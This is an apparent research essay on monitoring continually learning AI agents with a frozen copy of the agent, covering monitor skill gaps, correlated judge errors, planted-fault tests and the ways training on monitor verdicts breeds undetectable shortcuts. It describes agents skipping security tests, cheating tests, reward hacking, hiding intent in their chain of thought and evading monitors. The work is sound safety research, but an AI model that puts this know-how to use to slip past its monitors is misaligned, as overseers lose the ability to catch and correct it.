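Aether wants as much learning as possible to stay in text. Its ideal is an agent like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that saves memories in ordinary language, makes a visible tool call whenever it writes one, and reasons in its chain of thought when it uses them. People can read, edit and roll back the memories. Aether also expects the choice to be somewhat self-reinforcing, since developers who build their tools around readable memory would find it hard to switch.

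Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that fixed weights can't support every kind of learning. Some algorithms learn by adjusting their weights over millions of steps. A model with fixed weights would have to reproduce the effect of those adjustments through its activations alone, which Byrnes considers impossible. If he is right, companies that want open-ended learning will eventually have to change the agent's weights, however good its notes are.

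*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues instead that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. The two positions are partly compatible, because an agent might do most office work without the open-ended learning that Byrnes has in mind. The experiments don't settle the matter. Learned files helped SEABench's assistant complete more tasks, but the notes of web-browsing agents brought no reliable gain. Writing knowledge into weights is also difficult. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on bare statements of invented facts were much better at reciting them than using them. Training on varied restatements cut that gap from 27.4 points to 5.4. The study's baseline was the original model with the fact in its prompt, a simple form of written memory.

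Another drawback of written memory, which Aether noted, is that an agent's acquired personality is easy to copy. Restoring the January notes doesn't affect copies made elsewhere, and the notes may even work in a different model. *Safe Personal RSI* moved a repair unchanged from one Qwen model to a larger one, and violations under strong attacks fell from 58 to 15 out of 84. Harmful instructions might transfer just as well.

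### What still works without new weights

Comparison works best with written memory, because engineers can remove the whole memory or a single note. A limit on divergence also applies in principle. *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression* (Inhar, 2026) measures the disruption from a memory update by the divergence between the agent's policies before and after it. The bound on rare harms holds for any two policies, whether they differ in weights or notes.

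In practice, such a limit would work badly because notes contain facts that the model couldn't guess. Suppose a note gives the name of a company server, which the model would otherwise produce once in a million attempts. Using the name adds almost 14 nats to the divergence, while skipping the security tests 60% of the time instead of 10% adds only 0.75. A limit low enough to prevent the bad habit would also stop the agent from using the server. Measuring the divergence also requires the model's token probabilities, which a company that rents its model may not have.

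The evidence on monitoring is encouraging for notes and instructions but less so for tools. Das and colleagues built a monitor that uses trained classifiers and GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agent's chain of thought. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harm from learned instructions and memory procedures but only 55% of the harm from tools, because a faulty tool can do damage that the agent never mentions in its reasoning. This monitor was not a frozen copy of the agent. A frozen copy would have to either work without the agent's notes or read them and risk adopting their bad advice.

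An agent's memory may also be stored in a form people can't read, such as a module of numbers that changes as the agent works. If engineers can switch this memory off, they can compare the agent with and without it, but they can't remove one lesson at a time. If the company saves the memory every night, they could use binary search to find the night when a habit appeared, provided the habit then persisted. Searching six months of saves would take about eight rounds. A divergence limit works as it does for notes, but a monitor can read only the agent's actions and reasoning.

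Memory shared between agents makes all three uses harder. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series by Aether, warns that if one agent develops a desire for influence, shared memory could spread it to others. Switching off the shared memory for one agent shows how the memory affects that agent, but other agents may still send it messages containing what they learned from the memory. To remove a bad lesson, the company would have to restore an earlier version of the memory for every agent at once. A divergence budget for each agent doesn't limit their combined harm. If a note gives each of 500 agents a 1% chance of leaking a password on its next task, about five will leak one. A frozen copy can still monitor each agent separately, but it might miss a plan that the agents have divided among themselves.

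## How well can a frozen monitor judge an agent that has outgrown it?

A frozen copy can still catch a stronger agent's misconduct if noticing it takes less skill than the agent's work. An agent in June might need an hour to work out why a server keeps crashing, but its frozen copy from January needs only a moment to see that the fix also switches off the security tests. Misconduct is harder to spot in a rewritten encryption routine, because judging whether the routine is safe can take as much expertise as writing it.

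In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models solve problems and check one another's answers. They measured a checker's usefulness by how much accuracy rose when only the answers it accepted were counted. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time, and its checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If the checker accepted 80% of the wrong answers, the gain would shrink to 3 points. In the study, the gains were largest in mathematics and logic. Models that solved more problems were generally also more accurate checkers, so a monitor that falls behind in skill probably gets worse at checking too.

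A monitor has another advantage if it can read the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) staged negotiations over a used car with a failing transmission, which the seller was instructed not to mention. A monitor with only 2 billion parameters read the seller's reasoning and messages, and warned the buyer when the seller was concealing something. Some sellers were about a hundred times larger than the monitor. The warnings made buyers walk away more often, although weaker buyers often accepted a bad deal anyway. This was a fairly easy test, because the secret was in the seller's instructions and was likely to appear in its reasoning.

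The January copy can fall behind the agent in skill, in knowledge of what has changed since January, and in its ability to follow the agent's reasoning. The company needs to know which of these is happening, because it can give the copy documents it lacks but can't make it more skilled while keeping it frozen.

### Outpaced in skill

The most direct measurements come from METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, gave each agent an ordinary software task and a second task to complete without alerting a monitor. The second task might be to install a program with a known security flaw, or just to copy a line of text into a file. The monitor received the instructions for the ordinary task and a transcript of the agent's work, and estimated the probability that the agent was also doing something else.

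METR set the alarm threshold separately for each pair of models, so that the monitor flagged 5% of the runs in which the agent did only its ordinary task. Without a fixed false-alarm rate, a monitor could catch every misbehaving agent by flagging every run.

METR ranked models by their time horizon, which is roughly how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Monitors with longer horizons caught more, while agents with longer horizons were better at evading them. When the monitor couldn't see the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's horizon to the monitor's helped predict how often the agent succeeded unnoticed. A frozen monitor's horizon stays fixed, so this ratio rises as the agent improves.

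Access to the agent's reasoning made up for some of this. The monitors' average catch rate for GPT-5 was 52% with its reasoning hidden and 80% with it visible, according to figures METR corrected in July 2026. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose only from 72% to 78%, perhaps because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning.

The directions of these trends are more reliable than the numbers. The tests used six ordinary tasks and nine secret ones, and nobody had trained the agents to do both at once. Even with 120 clean runs, only about six determine where the 5% threshold falls. Some of the resulting error ranges were about 50 points wide.

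The weakest monitors sometimes missed the second task altogether. Others described it accurately in their reviews but didn't consider it suspicious enough to flag. An older monitor's context window can also be too short. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't process 23% of the transcripts for this reason, and METR counted those as runs in which the monitor suspected nothing. A January copy would have the same problem if the agent's rollouts outgrew its context window. Visible reasoning gives a monitor more evidence, but it also makes transcripts longer and therefore more likely to exceed that limit.

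Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight changes as the gap widens. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that each will win:

P(monitor wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − monitor's rating)/400)).

Engels and colleagues had models play four games against one another and gave each model two ratings per game, one as attacker and one as monitor. A monitor wins half the time against an attacker with the same rating, 24% of the time if it is rated 200 points lower, and 9% if it is rated 400 points lower. They plotted these ratings against the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The success rates below are for a gap of 400 points in general rating, at which people would prefer the stronger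 model's answer ten times out of eleven.

| Game | What the monitor must do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | What the attacker gains from greater general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help four other players find the one secret killer | 13.5% | A steady improvement |
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing two models argue | 51.7% | Almost nothing |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% | A steep improvement |
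| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% | Almost nothing |

These estimates assume the best available arrangement, which may be a chain in which the monitor vets a slightly stronger model, that model vets a stronger one, and so on. The chain works only if every step succeeds. The options include a chain with a single step, so a lone frozen copy could do no better on these estimates. The Debate figure is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

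The last column matters most for a frozen copy, because the copy's own rating no longer changes. In Debate and Wargames, a more capable attacker was hardly any better at the game. A frozen monitor's performance in these games should therefore decline little as the agent improves, though in Wargames it would have been poor from the start. In Mafia and Backdoor Code, its performance would keep getting worse as the agent improves.

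Stronger models won more often even in Backdoor Code because more of their programs worked as intended, not because they hid their faults better. When a fault worked, a monitor was about as likely to find it in a strong model's program as in a weak one's. This is somewhat encouraging, but the programs were short and the faults were often obvious to people. Engels and colleagues also had to tell the models to misbehave, and acting out an escape in a story is very different from a real escape.

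Six months of learning at one company may not open a general gap as wide as 400 points, but the gap could still be very wide on the company's own code, where the agent has had all its practice.

### What the copy never learned

Even an agent that gains no general skill will learn facts that the copy lacks, such as how the company's internal libraries work.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested models as judges by using each one's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models. Each judge underrated the models that were more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong. Suppose the January copy answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the June agent answers those and 20 more correctly. The copy would mark those 20 answers wrong.

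A frozen monitor can mistake unfamiliar work for misconduct, which makes real misconduct harder to detect. Suppose the monitor gives each rollout a suspicion score. In January, honest rollouts average 0 and harmful ones 2.5, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.64 flags 5% of honest rollouts and 80% of harmful ones. By June, unfamiliar libraries have raised the honest average to 1, while the harmful average is still 2.5. The old threshold now flags 26% of honest rollouts. If an engineer raises it to 2.64 to bring false alarms back to 5%, the monitor catches only 44% of harmful rollouts, even though neither the monitor nor those rollouts have changed.

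Aether's *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a monitor without access to the agent's memories is at a clear disadvantage. The paper says this about monitors that aren't fully trusted, but a frozen copy would lack the same information. The obvious remedy is to show the copy what the agent has learned, but reading the agent's memories could weaken the case for trusting the copy.

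Suppose the agent skips the security tests on a ticket, and its memory contains the note "Security tests now run every night, so don't wait for them."

| | The note is true | The note is false |
|---|---|---|
| The copy reads the note | Correctly raises no alarm | Misses the fault |
| The copy doesn't read the note | Raises a false alarm | Correctly raises an alarm |

If the copy treats whatever it reads as true, a false note will change its verdict just as a true one would. To prevent this, the company has to supply the fact from a source the agent can't edit, such as the settings of the nightly test system or documentation written by staff. It could also have the copy judge each rollout twice, with and without the agent's notes, and send a person every case where the notes changed the verdict. No experiments have tested either idea, and both take staff time.

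Aether counts readable notes as another place to look for warning signs, alongside the agent's reasoning and actions. An agent that learns through its weights has no such notes, so the company can update the monitor only with documents from elsewhere. No one seems to have measured how quickly a monitor's knowledge goes out of date in either case.

### Reasoning that reveals less

A chain of thought helps a weaker monitor only if the monitor can follow it and it contains what matters. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), scores these two conditions separately. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage* is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same final output. The paper provides instructions that let any capable language model assign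 both scores. Several leading models of 2025 received high scores for their reasoning on difficult benchmarks. The scores describe a model's ordinary reasoning, and Emmons and colleagues say that developers still need separate tests for models that try to evade a monitor.

The company could adapt coverage to the January copy by removing the last step from samples of the agent's reasoning and asking the copy to predict what the agent did next. If the copy predicted 90% of actions correctly in January and 60% in June, it would probably be getting worse at following the agent's reasoning. This test is hypothetical. Accuracy could also fall because the agent had started using tools the copy had never seen.

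More capable models can reason less openly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines this as the chain of thought containing less incriminating information about misbehaviour. Astra also has more control over what it writes there, and it sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to.

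OpenAI bases its concern largely on those adversarial tests. It has seen no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and suggests the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also judges Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. But if the monitors that raised those flags read the chain of thought, part of the drop could be due to less revealing reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

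The comparison of Astra and Sol shows that a developer can't assume an agent's reasoning will stay equally useful for monitoring. They are separately released models, though, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent's reasoning becomes less revealing as it learns during deployment. Training an agent against a monitor's verdicts may also make its reasoning less honest, which is a separate problem from the frozen copy's age.

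Design changes could remove much more of the evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, which reuse the same layers so that a model can do more computation before it writes each token. They worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. A learning agent's memory might also make its reasoning unreadable. Aether warns that an agent able to read and write an opaque memory without producing tokens could reason there indefinitely, and a monitor would see only its actions.

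### Does shared ancestry help?

A frozen copy shares the agent's training up to the freeze, which might help it follow the agent's reasoning but might also leave both with the same blind spots. No one seems to have tested a frozen copy as the monitor of its own descendant. The available evidence comes from other groups of models, and most of it suggests that a judge does worse when it is similar to the model it judges.

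Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong choices per question, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models that shared a developer or a basic design were more likely to agree. One pair of Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, and one appears to be built on the other, as a learning agent is built on its frozen copy.

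In the earlier example, the frozen copy can answer 70 questions out of 100, the agent can answer 90, and both get the last ten wrong. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the copy would pass six of these ten mistakes and flag four. It would also flag the 20 correct answers that only the agent can give, so 20 of its 24 flags would be false alarms. If their wrong answers match 97% of the time, it would pass almost all ten mistakes.

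Judges also give higher marks to models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models marked the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. One judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model, which scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test, and 67% of the answers from a Llama model, which scored 51%.

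Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity allows for the fact that two accurate models will often agree even if their errors are unrelated. If two models are each right 90% of the time, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually match on 96%, they have 14 of the 18 possible percentage points of agreement above chance, which gives a similarity of 0.78. They also share eight of every ten errors. The full measure uses each model's probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. The researchers also found that models' errors become more alike as models become more capable, so using a judge from another company doesn't fully solve the problem.

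Lu and colleagues likewise found that checking helped least when a model checked its own answers, more when it checked a relative's, and most when it checked a model from another family. Strong models were especially likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their relatives. But self-checking may have helped less partly because Qwen3 models already paused to check themselves in 96% of their answers, so a second check by the same model had less to add. The older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models did so in only 1 to 2%.

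Drift might therefore make the copy a better monitor in one way, because the copy and the agent should share fewer errors as the agent changes. But the copy also falls behind in skill and knowledge, and no one has measured which effect is larger. The copy is more likely to overlook faults that it shares with the agent, such as any that the January audit missed, than a bad habit that the agent acquired in May.

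Models may also go easy on their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate their own code and computer actions, either in the same conversation or in a new one where the work was presented as coming from a user. For code, the researchers measured how well the ratings separated patches that passed their tests from patches that failed, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The models scored 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when they rated a patch from their previous turn, and 0.89 when they wrote and rated it in a single turn.

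The models overrated bad work more than good work. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve code that implemented a malicious instruction planted in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Letting models reason for longer did not consistently improve their ratings.

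The bias depended on where the work appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had written the work. Simply telling a model that it had written the work did not produce the bias. The effect of position is fairly good news for a frozen copy, which can read every rollout in a new conversation. A company that saves money by asking the agent to rate its own work at the end of each ticket would get biased ratings. Khullar and colleagues also warn that tests on a fixed set of examples can make a self-monitor look better than it is, because the bias is weaker for work the model did not write.

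The company could add unrelated monitors to the frozen copy, but they would add less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language-model judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. The ten were worth only about 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for averaging correlated measurements gives the same answer:

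effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5.

At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than about 1/0.21 = 4.8 independent ones. If the company instead ran the January copy ten times on each rollout, and the correlation between runs was 0.8, the ten runs would be worth about 1.2 independent ones. Paying for a better judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of judge and found that the two made many of the same errors, even with each vendor's more expensive models. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that judges share before relying on their agreement.

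### Setting an expiry date

The company can't tell from the number of alerts that its monitor is failing. Suppose its agents complete 10,000 rollouts a month, ten of which are harmful. Engineers keep the false-alarm rate at 5% while the monitor's catch rate falls from 80% to 44%, as in the bell-curve example.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful rollouts caught | 8 | 4 |
| Harmful rollouts missed | 2 | 6 |
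| False alarms | 500 | 500 |
| Total alerts | 508 | 504 |

The monitor misses three times as many harmful rollouts in June as in January, but the number of alerts that staff review barely changes, from 508 to 504. In both months, at least 98% of the alerts are false. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would cut the false alarms to about 50, but the monitor would then catch only 47% of harmful rollouts in January and 14% in June.

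To notice the decline, the company has to plant faults whose answers it already knows. No published test for an expired frozen monitor seems to exist, but the company could build one on METR's method of fixing the false-alarm rate:

1. In January, decide the lowest acceptable catch rate and write it down.
2. Each month, collect recent rollouts by the agent that people have checked and found honest. Set the threshold so that the copy flags 5% of them.
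3. Add known faults to other recent rollouts, in a sandbox, at several levels of difficulty.
4. Measure the share that the copy catches, and retire it as monitor if the share falls below the limit.

The rollouts have to be recent. The copy's weights don't change, so its score on January's examples would stay the same apart from random variation, and those examples contain none of the libraries that confuse it in June. As with the monitor's ordinary scores, the agent must not learn from the results.

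The company should set the limit by how much undetected harm it can accept. If it can accept missing four harmful rollouts a month and expects ten, the monitor has to catch at least 60%. With 200 planted faults, the measured rate has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the company should retire the monitor when the measured rate drops below 67%. It should choose this number in January, because replacing a monitor is expensive and by June that expense will give somebody a reason to argue for a lower one.

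Suppose the tests give these catch rates, with equal numbers of faults at each level:

| Planted fault | January | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in a single command | 98% | 96% | 85% |
| Visible only across several steps | 82% | 66% | 35% |
| Visible only to someone who knows the company's tools | 60% | 33% | 12% |
| Average | 80% | 65% | 44% |

The company should retire the copy in March. If it had planted only the easiest faults, it would have kept the copy past June, when the monitor was missing most of the harder ones. The average is meaningful only if the mix of planted faults resembles the harm the agent might do, so the company has to add harder faults as the agent becomes capable of them.

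Setting the 5% threshold requires many honest rollouts. With 120, the true false-alarm rate could easily be from about 1% to 9%. With 600, the range narrows to between 3% and 7%. If reviewers missed faults in some of these rollouts, the threshold will be too high and the monitor will catch less.

The number of harmful rollouts is even harder to estimate. If staff inspect 300 rollouts that the monitor did not flag and find nothing wrong, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. With about 9,500 unflagged rollouts each month, that would mean 95 harmful ones, far more than the ten the company assumed. If the real number were 20, a monitor would have to catch 80% of them to limit the misses to four, and the copy would have only just met that requirement on the day it started.

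Planted faults can also show why the copy is failing. Engineers can give it the company's current documentation and repeat the test. If its catch rate recovers, it lacked knowledge, and the company can keep using it with the documentation. Engineers can also hide the agent's reasoning from the copy. If hiding it lowered the catch rate sharply in January but makes no difference in June, the reasoning no longer helps the copy catch faults. If the documentation doesn't help and a stronger monitor catches the same faults from the same transcripts, the copy probably lacks skill, and the company will have to replace it.

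## What happens when the agent learns from the monitor's verdicts?

Even a monitor that is skilled enough for its job can fail if its verdicts affect what the agent learns. A frozen copy's blind spots don't change. If training favours whatever the copy passes, bad work that falls into those blind spots becomes more common along with good work, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive the monitor.

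Verdicts can reach the agent in several ways:

- The company uses the monitor's score as a reward, or subtracts a penalty for each flagged rollout.
- The monitor blocks an action, and the agent saves a note about what happened. On the next ticket, the note may lead it to run the security tests, or to look for another way of skipping them.
- The company discards flagged rollouts and trains the agent on the rest.

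Discarding flagged rollouts puts pressure on the agent to pass the monitor, even though it looks like ordinary data cleaning because nobody rewards the agent for a good score.

### Training on approved work

Suppose 90% of the coding agent's rollouts are honest. In 8% it skips the security tests in plain view, and in 2% it skips them in a way that the copy can't tell from honest work. The copy flags 80% of the plain cases and 5% of everything else. After each round, the company trains the agent on the unflagged rollouts until it produces the three kinds in the same proportions as that data.

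| Rounds of training | Honest | Skips tests in plain view | Skips tests unnoticeably | Share of skipping that the copy catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 65% |
| 1 | 96.1% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 39% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 16% |
| 3 | 97.7% | 0.1% | 2.2% | 8% |

The filtering reduced how often the agent skips the tests, from 10% of rollouts to about 2%. But the copy catches almost none of the remaining cases, even though it hasn't changed.

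The result is worse if skipping the tests helps the agent finish its work. Suppose the company also discards rollouts that don't complete their ticket. If honest rollouts complete 60% of tickets and those that skip the tests complete 90%, the ratio of unnoticeable skipping to honest work rises by half each round. It starts at 2 to 90 and is 58 times higher after ten rounds, when unnoticeable skipping makes up 56% of all rollouts. At Cursor's pace of five hours a cycle, ten rounds would take about two days. The agent would have moved only 1.6 nats from where it began, so a divergence budget of 2 nats would not have stopped it.

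Without the copy's filter, plain skipping would have spread too. With the filter, the agent learned only the shortcut that the company's monitor can't detect.

### How true reward rises and falls

The standard measurements of this effect come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and used them as fixed judges. They then optimized a language model's answers to score highly with one of these judges, and used the large model's scores for the same answers as the "true" reward.

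Gao and colleagues optimized against the judge's score using RL and *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Under both methods, the judge's score kept climbing while the true reward rose, peaked and fell. Best-of-n changes no weights, so selection alone was enough to cause the fall.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The true reward R, relative to its starting level, followed these curves:

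best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

RL: R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

Here α sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends downward. Both depend on the judge. The RL curve peaks where its slope, α − β − β · ln d, is zero, at d = exp(α/β − 1).

For example, with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5, or about 20 nats. The table also includes a judge's score that rises in proportion to d. This is a rough approximation, because Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted the judges' scores well.

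| KL divergence | d | Judge's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 nats | 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 20 nats | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 64 nats | 8 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| 148 nats | 12.2 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| 225 nats | 15 | 15.0 | −1.2 |

At 148 nats, the agent is no better than when it started, but an engineer who sees only the judge's score would think it had improved throughout.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question. The formula then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers, which is about 10 nats.

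Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike any in the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may give high scores to answers that are far too long. Random errors in the judge can't explain the fall. If the judge's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance, the true reward keeps rising half as fast as the score.

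In these experiments, the divergence penalty acted like stopping the training early. It didn't improve the true reward that the model reached at a given distance from its starting point, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so the larger model didn't exploit the judge much sooner. This is mildly reassuring about agents that become more capable, but the comparison covers only two sizes, and neither model could manipulate a judge deliberately. Gao and colleagues caution that their curves may no longer hold once models can. Their judges also rated the quality of single answers, whereas a monitor has to look for misconduct in long rollouts.

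### What researchers have found since

The same curve can appear without a separate judge. Direct alignment methods train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those in the dataset. The RL formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A company therefore can't avoid the problem by deleting the monitor's scores and training on a dataset of approved and rejected outputs.

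A judge that has learned from more examples can withstand more pressure, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on how much true reward anyone can gain by using M pairwise comparisons within a divergence budget of K nats:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. If p is 1, 10,000 comparisons can support a divergence budget of 9.9 nats, and a million can support 14.5. A hundred times as much data raises the limit on the gain by only about a fifth. Diverging further than the data supports can't raise that limit, and the agent may start exploiting the judge's errors.

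The proof assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve. Aouad and colleagues tested how the best true reward depends on the amount of data, using judges of up to 4 billion parameters trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best true reward grew about as slowly as the formula predicts. For the smallest judge, a logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of a logarithm, but both grow slowly. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool and did not train an agent against the judges.

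A frozen copy gets no new comparisons, so by analogy its safe budget doesn't grow however long the agent keeps learning. The budget may even shrink, because p falls as the agent's work moves away from what the copy had learned by January. At p = 0.01, the same 10,000 comparisons support only 5.3 nats.

A model may learn to exploit a judge even when the judge has the right answers. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics. The judge, a language model three times as large, could see the correct answer to every problem. The small model still learned to exploit it, and the small model's true reward collapsed.

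Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often sit on narrow peaks, where a small change to the model would lose most of the reward. They add a training term that penalises steep changes in the reward as the weights change, which steers the model towards broader peaks. The term prevented the collapse in this experiment and worked better than a divergence penalty across their experiments. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't rule out a broad peak that is also wrong. This term won't help if the copy scores a whole class of shortcuts as good work.

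### When the judge reads the agent's reasoning

A monitor that reads the chain of thought is more vulnerable to this pressure, because the agent can change its stated reasoning without changing its actions. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a reasoning model by RL on coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating the tests instead of writing working code. GPT-4o, a weaker model, read the rollouts and looked for cheating.

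Two kinds of cheating became widespread during training. The monitor caught about 95% of cases when it read the agent's reasoning and about 60% when it saw only the actions. This is encouraging for using a frozen copy as a monitor, since the monitor here was less capable than the agent.

Baker and colleagues then added the monitor's verdicts on the reasoning to the reward, so that the model lost reward for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model revealed much less of this intention in its reasoning but still cheated at a significant rate. They recommend that developers avoid putting strong pressure on the chain of thought, even if the model cheats more often as a result.

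RL that doesn't directly train the reasoning seems less harmful. OpenAI's later study, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, found that RL at the scale then in use at the frontier didn't appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor, and that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less revealing, which is a reason to keep measuring how RL affects monitorability.

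### Keeping verdicts out of training

The simplest response is to let the frozen copy block actions and alert staff, but keep its verdicts out of the agent's training and memory. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Aether is unsure how hard this separation will be to maintain.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run, and offers initial guidelines. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one of OpenAI's guidelines is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade chain-of-thought monitors.

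Under the guidelines, developers should still tune graders so that models lose reward for exploiting their test environments. Such a grader puts pressure on the agent's actions, and if it is fixed, the agent can learn its blind spots. The guidelines cover only RL training, and The Indian Express notes that they exclude internal and external deployment. The developer of a learning agent would have to apply the same rule to live data.

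Keeping the reasoning away from the graders is difficult. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several failures. In the most recent, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's training episodes. These exposures make the models' reasoning harder to trust, though they don't prove that any of the models learned to hide it.

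In a live product, verdicts could also reach the agent's training through people. Suppose the copy raises an alert, a programmer reads it and undoes the agent's edit, and the company rewards the agent for edits that survive. The verdict then affects the reward. To prevent this, the company would have to exclude from training every rollout in which a person saw an alert. But that would also discard flagged work, so the agent would still learn mostly from work the copy did not flag.

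### Withholding updates

Aether suggests a learning method with reversible updates. If the monitor rejects an output, the agent tries again, and the system withholds any update until the monitor approves an output. The agent never learns from the rejected output, so it doesn't practise the misconduct or remember that the monitor caught it. Aether doesn't expect the method to make agents much less capable. If another model corrects an output before it is used, the system can also skip the update for that output.

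Withholding updates keeps the verdict from reaching the agent through rewards or memories, but the verdict still selects which outputs are kept. An agent that retries until it gets approval produces the same mix of outputs as one whose flagged outputs the company discards. If each update makes the approved output more likely, the table of skipped tests applies unchanged.

To remove the selection completely, the company would have to ignore the verdicts when choosing training rollouts, and so train on some that the copy had flagged. That would be dangerous if the misconduct completed the ticket and earned a reward. As a compromise, the company could have people grade a random sample of all rollouts, flagged or not, and let the agent learn only from those grades. The graders' blind spots, rather than the copy's, would then shape the agent. This is untested, and the expense of grading would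 slow the agent's learning.

### A monitor held in reserve

If some pressure on the monitor is unavoidable, the company can keep a second monitor out of training and use it only to measure how well the first is working. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the large reward model's scores showed the fall that the judges' scores did not. The large model wasn't fully separate from training, since the judges had learned from its preferences, but the language model never directly optimised the large model's scores.

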